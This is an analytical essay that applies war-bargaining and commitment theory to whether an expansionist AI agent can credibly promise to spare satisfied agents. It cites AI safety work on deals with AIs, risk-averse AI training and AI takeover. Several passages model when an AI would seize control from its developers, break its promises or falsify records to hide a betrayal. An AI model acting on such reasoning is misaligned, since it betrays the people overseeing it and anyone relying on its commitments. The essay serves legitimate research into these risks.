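# Can an expansionist AI agent credibly promise to spare the holdings of satisfied agents?

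## What does the expansionist offer, and to whom?

When one state grows faster than its neighbours, they can join forces against it, and it can try to keep them apart by offering terms to some of them. Scholars of international relations have long studied this contest. Writers on AI safety have studied the related question of whether humans could make deals with AI agents that might otherwise rebel, and whether either side would believe the other. A similar problem would arise among AI agents if several controlled their own resources and one wanted as much as it could get.

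Suppose four AI agents share a world. Each controls some mix of computing hardware, energy and money, which we can count in a single unit. One agent holds 40 units and is growing, partly by building and partly by seizing the machines of smaller agents. The other three hold 20 units each, which is all that any of them needs. The three could probably still stop the growing agent by combining their 60 units, but in a few years they could not. The growing agent now tells each of them, "Stand aside, and I will never touch your 20 units."

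The growing agent is an *expansionist*, meaning that more resources always serve its goals better. The other three are *satisfied agents*. A finite amount of resources is enough to meet their goals, they already hold that amount, and they gain little or nothing from more. An agent's *holdings* are the resources it controls and wants to keep. The *guarantee* is the expansionist's promise not to take a satisfied agent's holdings if that agent stays out of its way.

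An agent that stays out of the way gives up *balancing*, or joining others to stop an agent from becoming dominant, however that agent gained its strength. It also gives up *collective policing*, a standing practice of jointly punishing any agent that seizes what belongs to another. The fourth agent's neighbours have grounds for both because it has seized holdings as well as built them. If it had only built, they would have grounds only for balancing. Whether they would still have grounds for policing if they could believe the guarantee is a separate question.

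States have made offers much like this one. The political scientist Timothy Crawford uses the term "selective accommodation" for a power's use of concessions and other inducements to detach a potential opponent from a hostile alliance or keep it from joining one. The expansionist case in his *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) is Germany's effort to accommodate the Soviet Union in 1939. His later book, *The Power to Divide* (2021), describes a bidding war in which the courted state weighs what each side offers and how credible each offer is. Crawford stresses that the bidder has to give something up, either at once or at a promised later date.

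The guarantee requires the expansionist to give up nothing now, only to leave the satisfied agents' holdings alone in the future. When Napoleon courted Tsar Alexander I in 1807, he offered him Finland and European Turkey, as the political scientist Randall Schweller recounts in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). A state that trades its allegiance for territory can at least see whether the territory arrives. The satisfied agents would receive only the expansionist's restraint, repeated each time it could take what they already have.

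The expansionist also doesn't have to persuade all three agents. If one stands aside, the other two have 40 units between them, the same as the expansionist, and if two stand aside, the last has only 20.

### Why satisfied agents are the natural buyers

Suppose the three, fighting together, would have a 70 per cent chance of winning and would then divide the loser's 40 units evenly. A satisfied agent that fights has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. If it wins, it keeps enough and gains about 13 extra units, which have no value to it. If it stands aside and the guarantee holds, it is certain to keep enough and uses no resources on a war.

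The result reverses if a second expansionist, which values every unit equally, takes the satisfied agent's place. Fighting now yields it 0.7 × 33.3, or about 23 units on average, while a guarantee that never fails yields 20. Unless it would lose more than about three units through the war itself, it will fight, and no promise limited to what it already has can dissuade it. The first expansionist would have to offer it a share of the spoils instead.

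Schweller sorts states in much this way. He places each state on a line according to how much it will sacrifice to extend what it has, minus how much it will sacrifice to defend what it has. "Wolves", whose aims have no limit, are at one end. "Jackals" are next to them, and are lesser aggressors that follow a wolf for a share of the gains. Satisfied agents correspond to the "lions" at the far end, great powers that will sacrifice a great deal to protect their possessions and very little to add to them.

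This is awkward for the expansionist, since lions are also the states that Schweller expects to do the balancing. But he thinks balancing is so burdensome that most states would rather avoid it, and that lions are tempted to leave it to others when they believe others will do it. The guarantee strengthens that temptation by giving each satisfied agent a reason to think that any necessary fight is someone else's responsibility.

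An expansionist can win over a satisfied agent by offering it little, but the agent has every reason to doubt the offer. Accepting a false guarantee is about the worst mistake it can make. By the time the promise fails, the expansionist may have absorbed the other two agents and hold 80 units to the satisfied agent's 20, with nobody left for the satisfied agent to join. Because it already had everything it needed, it could lose everything by accepting and had nothing to gain. Napoleon and Hitler both went on to attack powers they had earlier bought off.

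### Can an agent have enough?

All this assumes that satisfied agents can exist. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably not." They argue that some preferences can be satisfied, such as the preference for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not keep stockpiling canisters. A preference for making the world better has no such stopping point. A person with both preferences is insatiable overall, because spare resources can always go toward improving the world. An AI might have many preferences, and a single insatiable one would make the AI as a whole insatiable.

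An agent with a limited goal can still use resources without limit. If it is never quite sure it has achieved the goal, it can keep using resources to raise its confidence by tiny increments. If it wants to protect something until the end of time, it can keep building defences in case distant aliens turn up in a few million years. Even an AI that wanted only for one particular car to be red could use unlimited resources to check the paint and guard the car. And an agent that does need only a limited amount may need a whole galaxy, in which case the limit does not protect its neighbours there.

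The argument shows that such an agent always prefers more to less. Whether it would *fight* for more is a separate matter, and that is the one on which the guarantee depends. Economists have a standard formula for an agent that always wants more but cares about each addition less than the last:

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here *x* is what the agent holds, and α sets how fast it loses interest in having more. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a paper on instilling such attitudes in AI agents, gives an example with α = 0.01 and *x* in dollars. This agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, but it prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5. Once it has $600, its utility is 0.9975 out of a possible 1. More money could add no more than 0.0025, so it would stake its $600 on a fight for everything only if it were more than 99.75 per cent sure of winning. Although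 it is strictly speaking insatiable, in practice it behaves almost exactly like a satisfied agent.

A satisfied agent with $600, whose other preferences can yield at most 1 unit of utility, might also have one preference that does not fade, worth a millionth of a unit per dollar. At $600, this preference adds only 0.0006 units, too little to notice. At a billion dollars, it adds 1,000 units, and the agent will gamble its $600 on a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning that much. The agent's willingness to gamble therefore depends on how the value of this preference grows with the size of the prize. If it levels off at a low value, the agent will behave nearly as it would without the preference. If it grows in proportion to resources, a large enough prize will outweigh everything else, however weak the preference seemed when little was at stake.

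*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to think that some AI systems could fall on the favourable side. It discusses deals in which human developers make the promise and the AI has modest wants. Its leading example is an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score, which developers can grant while giving up almost nothing. The piece compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal to eat if they had to, but hunger doesn't stop people from being decent when they can get food honestly.

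If the AI conflicts with its developers only over wants that take few resources to satisfy, it should try to seize control only when its chance of success exceeds the fraction of full satisfaction it already gets multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep providing it. At 99 per cent satisfaction and 90 per cent confidence, it would need a chance of more than about 89 per cent. If its confidence fell to 50 per cent, the threshold would drop to just under 50 per cent, so even a satisfied AI has less reason to hold back when it doubts the developers' promise.

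Redwood Research acknowledges that the idea has limits. If nine-tenths of an AI's motivation takes little to satisfy and one-tenth is ambitious, an AI whose modest wants are met will act on its ambitious ones, though with a stronger fear of getting caught. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. In a trial of the procedure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. An expansionist looking for agents to accept its offer would face a similar difficulty, since an ambitious neighbour that is biding its time may look just like a contented one.

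Developers might also create satisfied agents on purpose. Shulman, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), suggested building systems that need few resources to be satisfied. Thornley and MacAskill, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), argue for training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, as in the formula above. They calculate that humans would have to offer a risk-neutral AI more than half the universe to dissuade it from attempting a takeover that it thinks has a 50% chance of success. A sufficiently risk-averse AI might accept about ten cents a day.

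There is now some evidence that the training can work. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that the training induces risk aversion, and that traits written as declarations do this more effectively than traits written as procedures. But the paper's worked example stops at hundreds of dollars, and a small insatiable preference would appear only at much higher stakes. Satisfied agents therefore look possible, and perhaps trainable, but it would be rash to assume that any given AI is one.

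The worry about endless defence also has more force when an expansionist is close by. An agent that wants to keep its holdings gains almost nothing by arming against aliens who may never come, but a good deal by arming against a neighbour twice its size. A satisfied agent under threat therefore has a use for more resources and may start to act like an expansionist itself. The expansionist can offer this agent safety, the one thing it still lacks. If the agent could believe the guarantee, it would no longer need the extra resources.

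### What would make the promise worth having

The expansionist may sincerely intend to keep its promise now, but the satisfied agents need to know what it will do years from now, when nobody has opposed it and it is stronger than all of them together. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides might prefer a deal to a fight but one of them cannot bind its later self to it. An agent whose goals always favour more resources has, on the face of it, a lasting reason to change its mind.

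A promise is *credible* if, when the time comes, its maker will have reason to keep it or be unable to break it. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, the economic historian Douglass North calls the first kind of credibility motivational and the second imperative, a distinction he takes from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. Ulysses made an imperatively credible commitment when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

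North applies the distinction to an absolute ruler who wants as much wealth as he can get. Such a ruler can collect more over time by letting his subjects keep part of what they produce, but they know that he may one day take everything. He can reassure them in two ways that don't depend on his honesty. He can arrange for the rules to benefit him as well as them, so that he has a reason to keep to them, or he can bind himself irreversibly by handing rights and coercive power to the subjects or their representatives.

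A promise is more credible if keeping it means giving up little, but the expansionist might still break it. Thornley and MacAskill think humans could credibly promise small payments to AIs, because a competent AI would know how little the payments cost humans and because humans could build up a long record of making them. Twenty units might matter just as little to an expansionist that had acquired millions. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI would still give up something by sparing humanity, even if only a little, and would need some reason to do so. An expansionist would also need a reason to spare the last 20 units, since by definition it has a use for them.

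The guarantee might be sincere but backed by nothing else, one that the expansionist's later interests will lead it to keep, or one that some device will stop it from breaking.

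## Why would a satisfied agent doubt the promise?

Suppose only the expansionist's present intentions back its promise. Most conflicts of interest end in a settlement rather than a fight, so a satisfied agent needs a particular reason to expect this settlement to fail. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell found one in their work on why states go to war.

### Why some deal always beats a fight

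Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something in a war, whoever wins. Suppose two people have $100 to divide. If they can't agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, and each has a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than $30.

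The same holds at other odds. Suppose one side would win with probability *p*, and fighting would inflict losses of *c*₁ on it and *c*₂ on its rival, measured as fractions of what is at stake. Both then prefer peace if that side receives a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It is as wide as the two losses combined, so the more a fight would destroy, the more room there is for a deal.

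Fearon assumed that the sides can divide the stakes finely and do not enjoy gambling. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that even without these assumptions, there is an alternative both sides would prefer to war. Two states that want the same indivisible territory could draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the destruction. But the loser of the draw could still go to war, so the commitment problem remains.

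### How a power shift removes the deal

To see what happens when one side grows, Fearon extends the model over many periods. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ in the first period and with a higher probability *p*₂ in every later one. This change in the odds is a power shift. Once it has happened, the rising state demands so much that its rival only just prefers accepting to fighting. It could try to make up for this in advance by giving its rival everything in the first period, but one generous period may not outweigh all the lean ones that follow. The declining state attacks at once if

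$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

Here *c* is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit that arrives a period later. Roughly, the declining state fights if it expects to lose a lot of power and its cost of fighting is low.

The two states in this model understand each other perfectly, and neither changes its aims. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival could win a war easily, even though it does not expect an attack. An expansionist could likewise break its guarantee without fighting, by demanding most of a much weaker satisfied agent's holdings.

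Fearon illustrates the problem with Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia had reason to promise restraint in the Balkans if that would prevent an attack. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

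The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, the rising side would have less to gain from growing. But both sides know that the declining side will prefer to give in when the time comes.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same difficulty in models of coups, civil wars and political parties that entrench their policies before losing office. In each, two actors divide a stream of benefits, worth 1 per period and *B* in total. Either can fight to secure part of it, and the amount an actor can secure this way is its *fallback value*, the least that any lasting deal must leave it. Let *M*₁(*t*) be the fallback value of the growing actor at time *t*, and *M*₂(*t*) that of the other actor.

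To prevent a fight now, the growing actor must offer the other at least *M*₂(*t*). In the current period it can hand over at most 1. In the future it can credibly offer only *B* − *M*₁(*t*+1), because it would fight rather than keep less than its own fallback value. The deal therefore fails if *M*₂(*t*) is greater than 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]. Rearranged, this is Powell's condition:

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

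The left side is how much the growing actor's power rises in one period. The right side is the surplus left after both actors receive their fallback values. If the rise exceeds the surplus, the other actor does better by fighting now than by accepting any deal the growing actor would later honour.

The rising side, here the expansionist, has to make the promise. Powell calls this side "temporarily weak", meaning weaker now than it will be later, even if it is already the stronger of the two. A satisfied agent that promises in return to stay out of the way has less and less reason to break its word, because fighting the expansionist becomes less attractive over time.

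If the odds of winning never changed, the condition could never hold, and sufficiently patient agents could keep the peace indefinitely. Growth threatens that peace by changing the odds.

### How likely must the promise be to hold?

A satisfied agent doesn't need to be certain that the expansionist will keep its word. Let *W* be the value to it of fighting now, *K* the value of a promise that the expansionist keeps, and *N* the value of one that it breaks. If the agent thinks the promise will hold with probability *q*, accepting is worth *qK* + (1 − *q*)*N*. Setting this equal to *W* gives the *acceptance threshold*, the lowest probability at which accepting is as good as fighting:

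$$q = \frac{W - N}{K - N}$$

Suppose the joint holdings of an expansionist and one other agent yield 1 unit per period, of which the other agent gets 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9, so 1 unit per period forever is worth 10 today. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.2 once, and the winner takes everything. The expansionist would win a fight now with probability 0.6. If the other agent leaves it alone for one period, the expansionist will grow on resources elsewhere, and its probability of winning will rise to 0.9. It will then either keep its promise forever or leave the other agent only its fallback value.

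The first agent values every unit equally. Fighting now gives it a 0.4 chance of 10, minus the 0.2 lost in fighting, so *W* = 3.8. A kept promise gives it 0.4 per period, so *K* = 4. If the expansionist breaks the promise, the agent gets 0.4 in the first period and then a fallback value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.8. Discounted by one period, the 0.8 becomes 0.72, so *N* = 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12. The threshold is 2.68 ÷ 2.88, or about 0.93.

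Offering the satisfied agent more would not help, as Powell's condition shows. The expansionist's fallback value rises from 5.8 to 8.8, so the left side of the condition is 0.9 × 8.8 − 5.8 = 2.12, which exceeds the surplus on the right, 10 − 5.8 − 3.8 = 0.4. Even if the expansionist gave up everything for one period and afterwards took no more than it could win by fighting, the satisfied agent would receive only 2.08, well below its fallback value of 3.8.

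A satisfied agent in the same position gets utility of 1 per period once it has 0.4, and its utility never rises further. Fighting is again worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 = 3.8. A kept promise now gives the agent utility of 1 in every period, so *K* = 10. A broken promise gives it utility of 1 for one period and then the same fallback value, so *N* = 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The threshold falls to 2.08 ÷ 8.28, or about 0.25.

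| Agent deciding whether to accept | Expansionist's chance now | *W* | *K* | *N* | Threshold *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values every unit equally | 0.6 | 3.8 | 4 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Satisfied, without allies | 0.6 | 3.8 | 10 | 1.72 | 0.25 |
| Satisfied, with allies | 0.2 | 7.8 | 10 | 1.72 | 0.73 |

The two kinds of agent measure utility on different scales, so only their thresholds are comparable. The satisfied agent's threshold is much lower because, as in the four-agent world, victory would bring it only units it has no use for. It should accept the guarantee even if it thinks the expansionist will probably break it, as long as the chance that the expansionist will keep the guarantee is better than one in four.

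Now suppose the satisfied agent has allies who would cut the expansionist's present chance of winning to 0.2 but could no longer help after it had grown. Fighting now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 = 7.8 to the satisfied agent, and the threshold rises to 6.08 ÷ 8.28, or about 0.73. The agent can probably secure what it needs by force, so it has less reason to risk relying on a promise. An agent that values every unit equally would refuse even a perfectly reliable guarantee, unless its allies were going to take nearly half of the joint holdings. The expansionist therefore needs the most credibility at the start, while its opponents can still combine.

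In this example, the probability that the expansionist keeps its word is zero, below the threshold of 0.25. After growing, the expansionist gets 0.6 per period if it keeps its word. If the satisfied agent's utility rises evenly with its holdings up to 0.4, the expansionist can leave it only 0.032 per period and take the other 0.968. The agent would accept that rather than fight, because 0.032 gives it exactly its fallback value. An agent that values every unit equally would hold out for 0.08. The same reluctance to fight that makes a satisfied agent easy to buy off also lets the expansionist take more from it later.

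A deal that needs no trust is almost good enough for the satisfied agent to accept. To avoid a fight, a stronger expansionist would leave the agent at most 0.12 per period. Together with one fully satisfied period at the start, this is worth 3.7 to the agent, while fighting is worth 3.8. But the deal would still take 70 per cent of the agent's holdings. For a promise to protect the full 0.4, something outside the model would have to give it at least a one-in-four chance of being kept.

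Slower growth makes it easier for a deal to prevent war, but it doesn't make the other agent's holdings any safer. Suppose the expansionist's chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.9 over ten periods instead of one, and the other agent valued every unit equally. The left side of Powell's condition would start at −0.31, well below the surplus of 0.4. The expansionist could give the other agent 0.65 in the first period, reduce this by 0.03 per period, and cut it to 0.08 when the growth stopped. Neither agent would ever do better by fighting, but the agent that began with 0.4 would end with a fifth of it.

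### Would AI agents grow fast enough?

Powell had doubts about applying his result to ordinary states. In earlier work he suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he also thought it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. AI agents might grow much faster than states.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that humanity, in a conflict with AI systems of roughly comparable power, would have little reason to trust a bargain that the AI side could later reopen from a much stronger position. He expects the AI side to keep getting stronger for three reasons. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems increasingly help to build better AI systems, which could make each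 improvement speed up the next.

Goldstein worries most about sudden shifts in power. He cites a list of such shifts that made war more likely, including Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme, which Israel tried to stop by bombing a reactor in 1981. A fast shift leaves the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or negotiate. Gradual shifts may be less dangerous, as Fearon found in a 1996 model of states bargaining over the sources of their own power.

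The argument transfers only partly to a contest among AI agents. If every agent improves at the same rate, their chances against one another stay the same, so power shifts only if one pulls ahead. An agent could do so through self-improvement, if an early lead compounds, or by gaining far more computing power than the rest, which is what an expansionist is trying to do. But Goldstein also points out that no obvious formula turns an AI system's test scores into a chance of winning a war, which makes it harder to infer the size of a power shift from steady progress on tests.

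One of Goldstein's remedies is to cap the growth of AI capabilities. In the worked example, a cap that kept the expansionist's chance of winning from rising above 0.7 would raise *N* to 3.52 and lower the satisfied agent's threshold from 0.25 to about 0.04. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. But this concession would be a large sacrifice for an expansionist, because it wants growth for its own sake. Someone would also have to enforce the cap.

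At the other extreme, the expansionist might become unbeatable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* (2025), a short application of Fearon's theory, puts the chance of this above 50 per cent for a country that develops superintelligent AI alone. Other countries could then not hold it to its earlier treaties. In the worked example, *N* falls to 1, the value of a single good period, but the satisfied agent's threshold rises only from 0.25 to 0.31, because a 10 per cent chance of winning later was already worth very little.

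An agent that foresees all this may still not fight, so standing aside doesn't prove that it believed the promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may fail to destroy the rival's programme, and the rival may have nuclear weapons. If fighting took 3 units from the satisfied agent instead of 0.2, then *W* and *N* would both equal 1, and the agent would lose nothing by accepting a promise it knew to be false.

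### Hidden information and other agents

Fearon and Powell leave private information out of their models to show that a deal can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. But real agents do hide things. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Fearon notes that Japan could not correct them by explaining how it planned to fight, because that would have spoiled the plan. Goldstein thinks such misjudgements are especially likely with AI, whose capabilities are hard to measure and whose conflicts would have no precedent. An agent that overestimates its chances will set *W* too high and may reject a guarantee that it should accept.

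The satisfied agent also has to guess what kind of agent is making the promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study this problem for a United States that might gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to assure other countries that it would not destroy them. Making a sacrifice to show goodwill would not distinguish a sincere state from an aggressive one, because the aggressive state gains even more from being left alone while it grows and so will make the same sacrifice. Patell and Guest add that a state's aims can change as it gains power or replaces its leaders, so even an accurate reading of its present intentions may be a poor guide to its later conduct.

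Uncertainty can also make it easier for the promise to succeed. A rival may doubt that overwhelming power is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use such power to destroy others. Patell and Guest argue that the promise then needs to reassure the rival only enough to keep it from starting a war. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise doesn't need to last forever either.

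Better information would not always bring peace. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s partly because it was unsure how much he wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it learned more. Powell uses the case to show that two states may fight because they have come to understand each other. A satisfied agent that could see an expansionist's goals clearly might learn that the expansionist does intend to take its holdings.

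The worked example also ignores the cost of defence after accepting a doubtful promise. A cautious agent might stand aside but keep arming in case the promise was broken, and it would pay for those defences in every period. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this cost as a separate cause of war, since a state may attack if permanent defence costs more than removing the threat.

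The example also has only two agents making decisions. Powell says his condition extends easily to more, but with several agents the value of fighting depends on who else will fight. Each agent that accepts the guarantee lowers *W* for the rest, so a promise too weak to persuade the first agent might be enough to persuade the last. Coalition models address which agents would side with each other and which agent the others would abandon.

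## When would the expansionist have its own reasons to keep its word?

In the worked example, the expansionist broke its promise because it gained by doing so. A deal is *self-enforcing* if each side keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. The guarantee would be self-enforcing if the expansionist, even after growing, still did better by leaving the satisfied agent's holdings alone. That could happen if taking them would use more resources than they are worth, if other agents would see the betrayal and stop cooperating, or if taking the holdings would destroy their value.

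### When taking the holdings costs too much

With the worked example's discount factor of 0.9 and war cost of 0.2, even an expansionist certain to win would lose more than it gained by fighting for holdings that yield less than 0.02 units per period. The satisfied agent's holdings yield 0.4, twenty times as much, so the cost of war alone won't protect them.

The expansionist also has a less damaging option than war: it can take a little at a time and leave the other agent to decide whether each loss is worth a fight. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this for two states bargaining over territory, where the territory a state holds now determines its odds of winning a later war.

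In each period the expansionist takes a share *x*ₜ of the total, and the other agent either accepts what is left or fights. The odds depend on the previous division, because the expansionist has not yet had time to turn its new gains into strength. If the other agent accepts, it gets one more period of peace but starts the next period weaker. The expansionist takes just enough to make fighting and accepting equally good:

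$$\frac{1-p(x_{t-1})}{1-\delta}-c=(1-x_t)+\delta\left[\frac{1-p(x_t)}{1-\delta}-c\right]$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the expansionist's chance of winning when it holds a share *x*, and *c* is the other agent's cost of war. The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the value of one period with the remaining share, followed by a chance to fight at the new odds. The other agent can't expect anything better later, because the expansionist will push it to the same point again.

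Fearon proved that war never breaks out in this model, as long as a small transfer changes the odds only slightly. The division stops changing only where

$$x^*-p(x^*)=c(1-\delta)$$

In this example, that means the expansionist's share is 0.02 greater than its chance of winning. In *Bargaining and War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2013) derive the same condition from a simplified version of the model.

Whether the division settles at such a point depends on how strongly resources affect the odds. One formula for this is

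$$p(x)=\frac{x^m}{x^m+(1-x)^m}$$

If *m* is 1, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. An expansionist with 60 per cent of the resources wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1/2, and 69 per cent of the time if *m* is 2. Scholars of international relations call a world with a low *m* defence-dominant, because a small state can hold out against a large one, and call a world with a high *m* offence-dominant.

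In one example, an expansionist starts with a 0.60 share and its opponent values every unit equally. If *m* is 1/2, the expansionist has to give some back and settles at about 0.54, because its opponent is stronger than a 0.40 share would suggest. If *m* is 2, the only balanced division leaves the expansionist with a share near 0.48, and this is a tipping point. An expansionist with less than that would shrink, but one that starts at 0.60 first demands about 0.607. Each gain improves its odds enough to support another demand, usually a larger one, until it takes everything with the 23rd.

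Fearon shows that these patterns hold under almost any bargaining procedure, whichever side makes the offers, provided that either side can always choose to fight and the division moves in only one direction. The exception is when *m* is 1. In that case, the side that makes the offers slowly eliminates the other.

A satisfied agent does much worse. In the table, it also starts with a share of 0.40, and its utility again rises linearly up to that share and stays flat beyond it.

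| Effect of resources on the odds | Opponent that values every unit equally | Satisfied opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (*m* = 1/2) | Ends with about 0.46 | Ends with about 0.09 |
| Proportional (*m* = 1) | Loses everything at the 200th demand | Loses everything at the 25th |
| Strong (*m* = 2) | Loses everything at the 23rd demand | Loses everything at the 8th |

As in the earlier example, the satisfied agent's reluctance to fight lets the expansionist take more from it. Even in a defence-dominant world, the satisfied agent ends with about a fifth of what it needs.

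The satisfied agent would be safer if its holdings were hard to divide. Fearon found that when territory can change hands only in fixed pieces, a patient state may fight rather than give up even the smallest piece. Suppose the satisfied agent's machines work only as a complete set, so the expansionist must take all of them or none. The satisfied agent would rather fight than lose everything, so the expansionist must choose between war and the status quo. Keeping its 0.60 forever is worth 6 to the expansionist. Fighting is worth 5.3 if *m* is 1/2, 5.8 if *m* is 1, and 6.7 if *m* is 2. It would therefore attack only if *m* is 2, and the guarantee would be self-enforcing in the other two cases.

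But these figures all assume that the expansionist gains strength only by taking from its opponent. In the earlier example, it grew on resources elsewhere, and its chance of winning rose to 0.9. Fighting for the complete set would then be worth 8.8, well above the 6 from keeping its word. A low *m* therefore helps the satisfied agent only if the expansionist does not grow too strong from other gains.

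Some holdings also affect the odds of winning a war more than their size suggests. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights, and other mountain ranges and rivers that give whoever controls them a large military advantage. The owner may prefer war to giving up a small piece of such ground, because the other side cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be the one power station that keeps its defences running. A guarantee that covered nearly all its holdings but left out that station would give it very little protection.

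Growth can also make an aggressor more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström note, citing the economists Beviá and Corchón, that a state that has already gained a lot risks more in a war and has less left to win. But the same gains improve its chance of winning, so growth could make it more or less cautious overall.

An expansionist with several opponents also has reason to avoid a fight with one of them, because it may need the resources against another. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that a state facing several challengers may do better to concede to one so it can still deter the others. He thinks selective concessions slowed the disintegration of the British Empire, while Spain under Philip IV hastened its decline by fighting to protect its reputation. An expansionist could leave a satisfied agent alone for the same reason, but only until it had beaten its other opponents.

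### When other agents are watching

If an expansionist breaks its word to one agent, it may lose the cooperation of the rest. Suppose that seizing a satisfied agent's holdings would bring it *g* extra units in every period, while the trust of other agents brings it *v* units in every period for as long as any of them remain. Let *s* be the chance that they will still be there next period. If a betrayal would end their trust for good, and the expansionist could still seize the holdings after they had gone, it does better to wait as long as

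$$\delta s v \geq g$$

If *g* is 0.4 and the other agents are certain to remain, their trust must be worth at least 0.44 per period to the expansionist for it to have its own reason to keep its word. If they have only an even chance of remaining, their trust must be worth at least 0.89. If nobody will remain, no value is high enough.

This last case undermines the others. In the four-agent world, suppose the three satisfied agents, A, B and C, decide in turn whether to accept the guarantee. Once A and B have decided, the expansionist has nobody else's trust to lose by betraying C. C knows this and will not trust the guarantee, however well the expansionist has treated the others. Sparing B therefore won't win C's trust, so the expansionist has no reason to do it. B can work this out too, and the same reasoning then applies to A.

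Treisman recounts a puzzle about a chain store in which the economist Reinhard Selten discovered this kind of unravelling. The store threatens a price war against anyone who opens a competing shop in any of its towns. In the last town it has no future competitors left to deter, so it will not fight there, and its threat then fails in every earlier town too. A promise can unravel in the same way.

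The usual way to stop the unravelling is to keep everyone from knowing which deal will be the last, so that *s* stays above zero in every period. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another online supplement to their book, accept that people seldom know they will never meet again. But they point out that the end is sometimes obvious, as when one side has become so strong that nobody could realistically punish it. An expansionist gets closer to that point each time it absorbs another agent. Its growth also lowers *v*, because it can increasingly take by force what it once needed others to give.

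Even an expansionist that had absorbed every agent it knew of might expect to meet new ones, perhaps because someone was still building them. That expectation would protect a satisfied agent only if the newcomers could find out how the expansionist had treated it and were strong enough for their trust to matter. An expansionist that controlled all the surviving records could break its word and tell the newcomers it had kept it.

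Uncertainty about the expansionist's character can also restore the value of a reputation. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed in 1982 that the chain store may fight early challengers if there is even a small chance that it enjoys price wars. A store that dislikes price wars will start one anyway so that later challengers believe it enjoys them.

Suppose A, B and C each think there is a 10 per cent chance that the expansionist is a promise-keeper, meaning that it would keep its word whatever it stood to gain by breaking it. Each will accept a promise that has at least a 25 per cent chance of holding, the same threshold as for the satisfied agent without allies. If later cooperation is valuable enough, a dishonest expansionist will keep its word to A, because a betrayal would show B and C that it is dishonest. It will keep its word to B one time in three, and it will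 always betray C.

A can then count on being spared while the others decide. B's chance of being spared is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓, or 40 per cent. If C sees the expansionist spare B, it should raise its estimate that the expansionist is honest to 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25 per cent, which is just enough for it to accept. All three agents can therefore be persuaded by a one-in-ten chance that the expansionist is honest, although a dishonest one would certainly betray C.

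The result also shows why a good record is weak evidence. A dishonest expansionist has exactly the same record as an honest one until it reaches B. A promise to spare someone, unlike a price war, also never ends, so the expansionist can go back and take A's holdings once C has made its decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would value promises for their own sake. They think people feel bound by promises because our ancestors dealt with the same partners again and again, and it was easier for evolution to produce a general dislike of cheating than one that switched off when cheating was safe. They see no reason why training an AI would produce the same general dislike. If they are right, the satisfied agents should start by putting the chance that the expansionist is honest well below 10 per cent. A smaller chance can still have the same effect if more agents have yet to decide.

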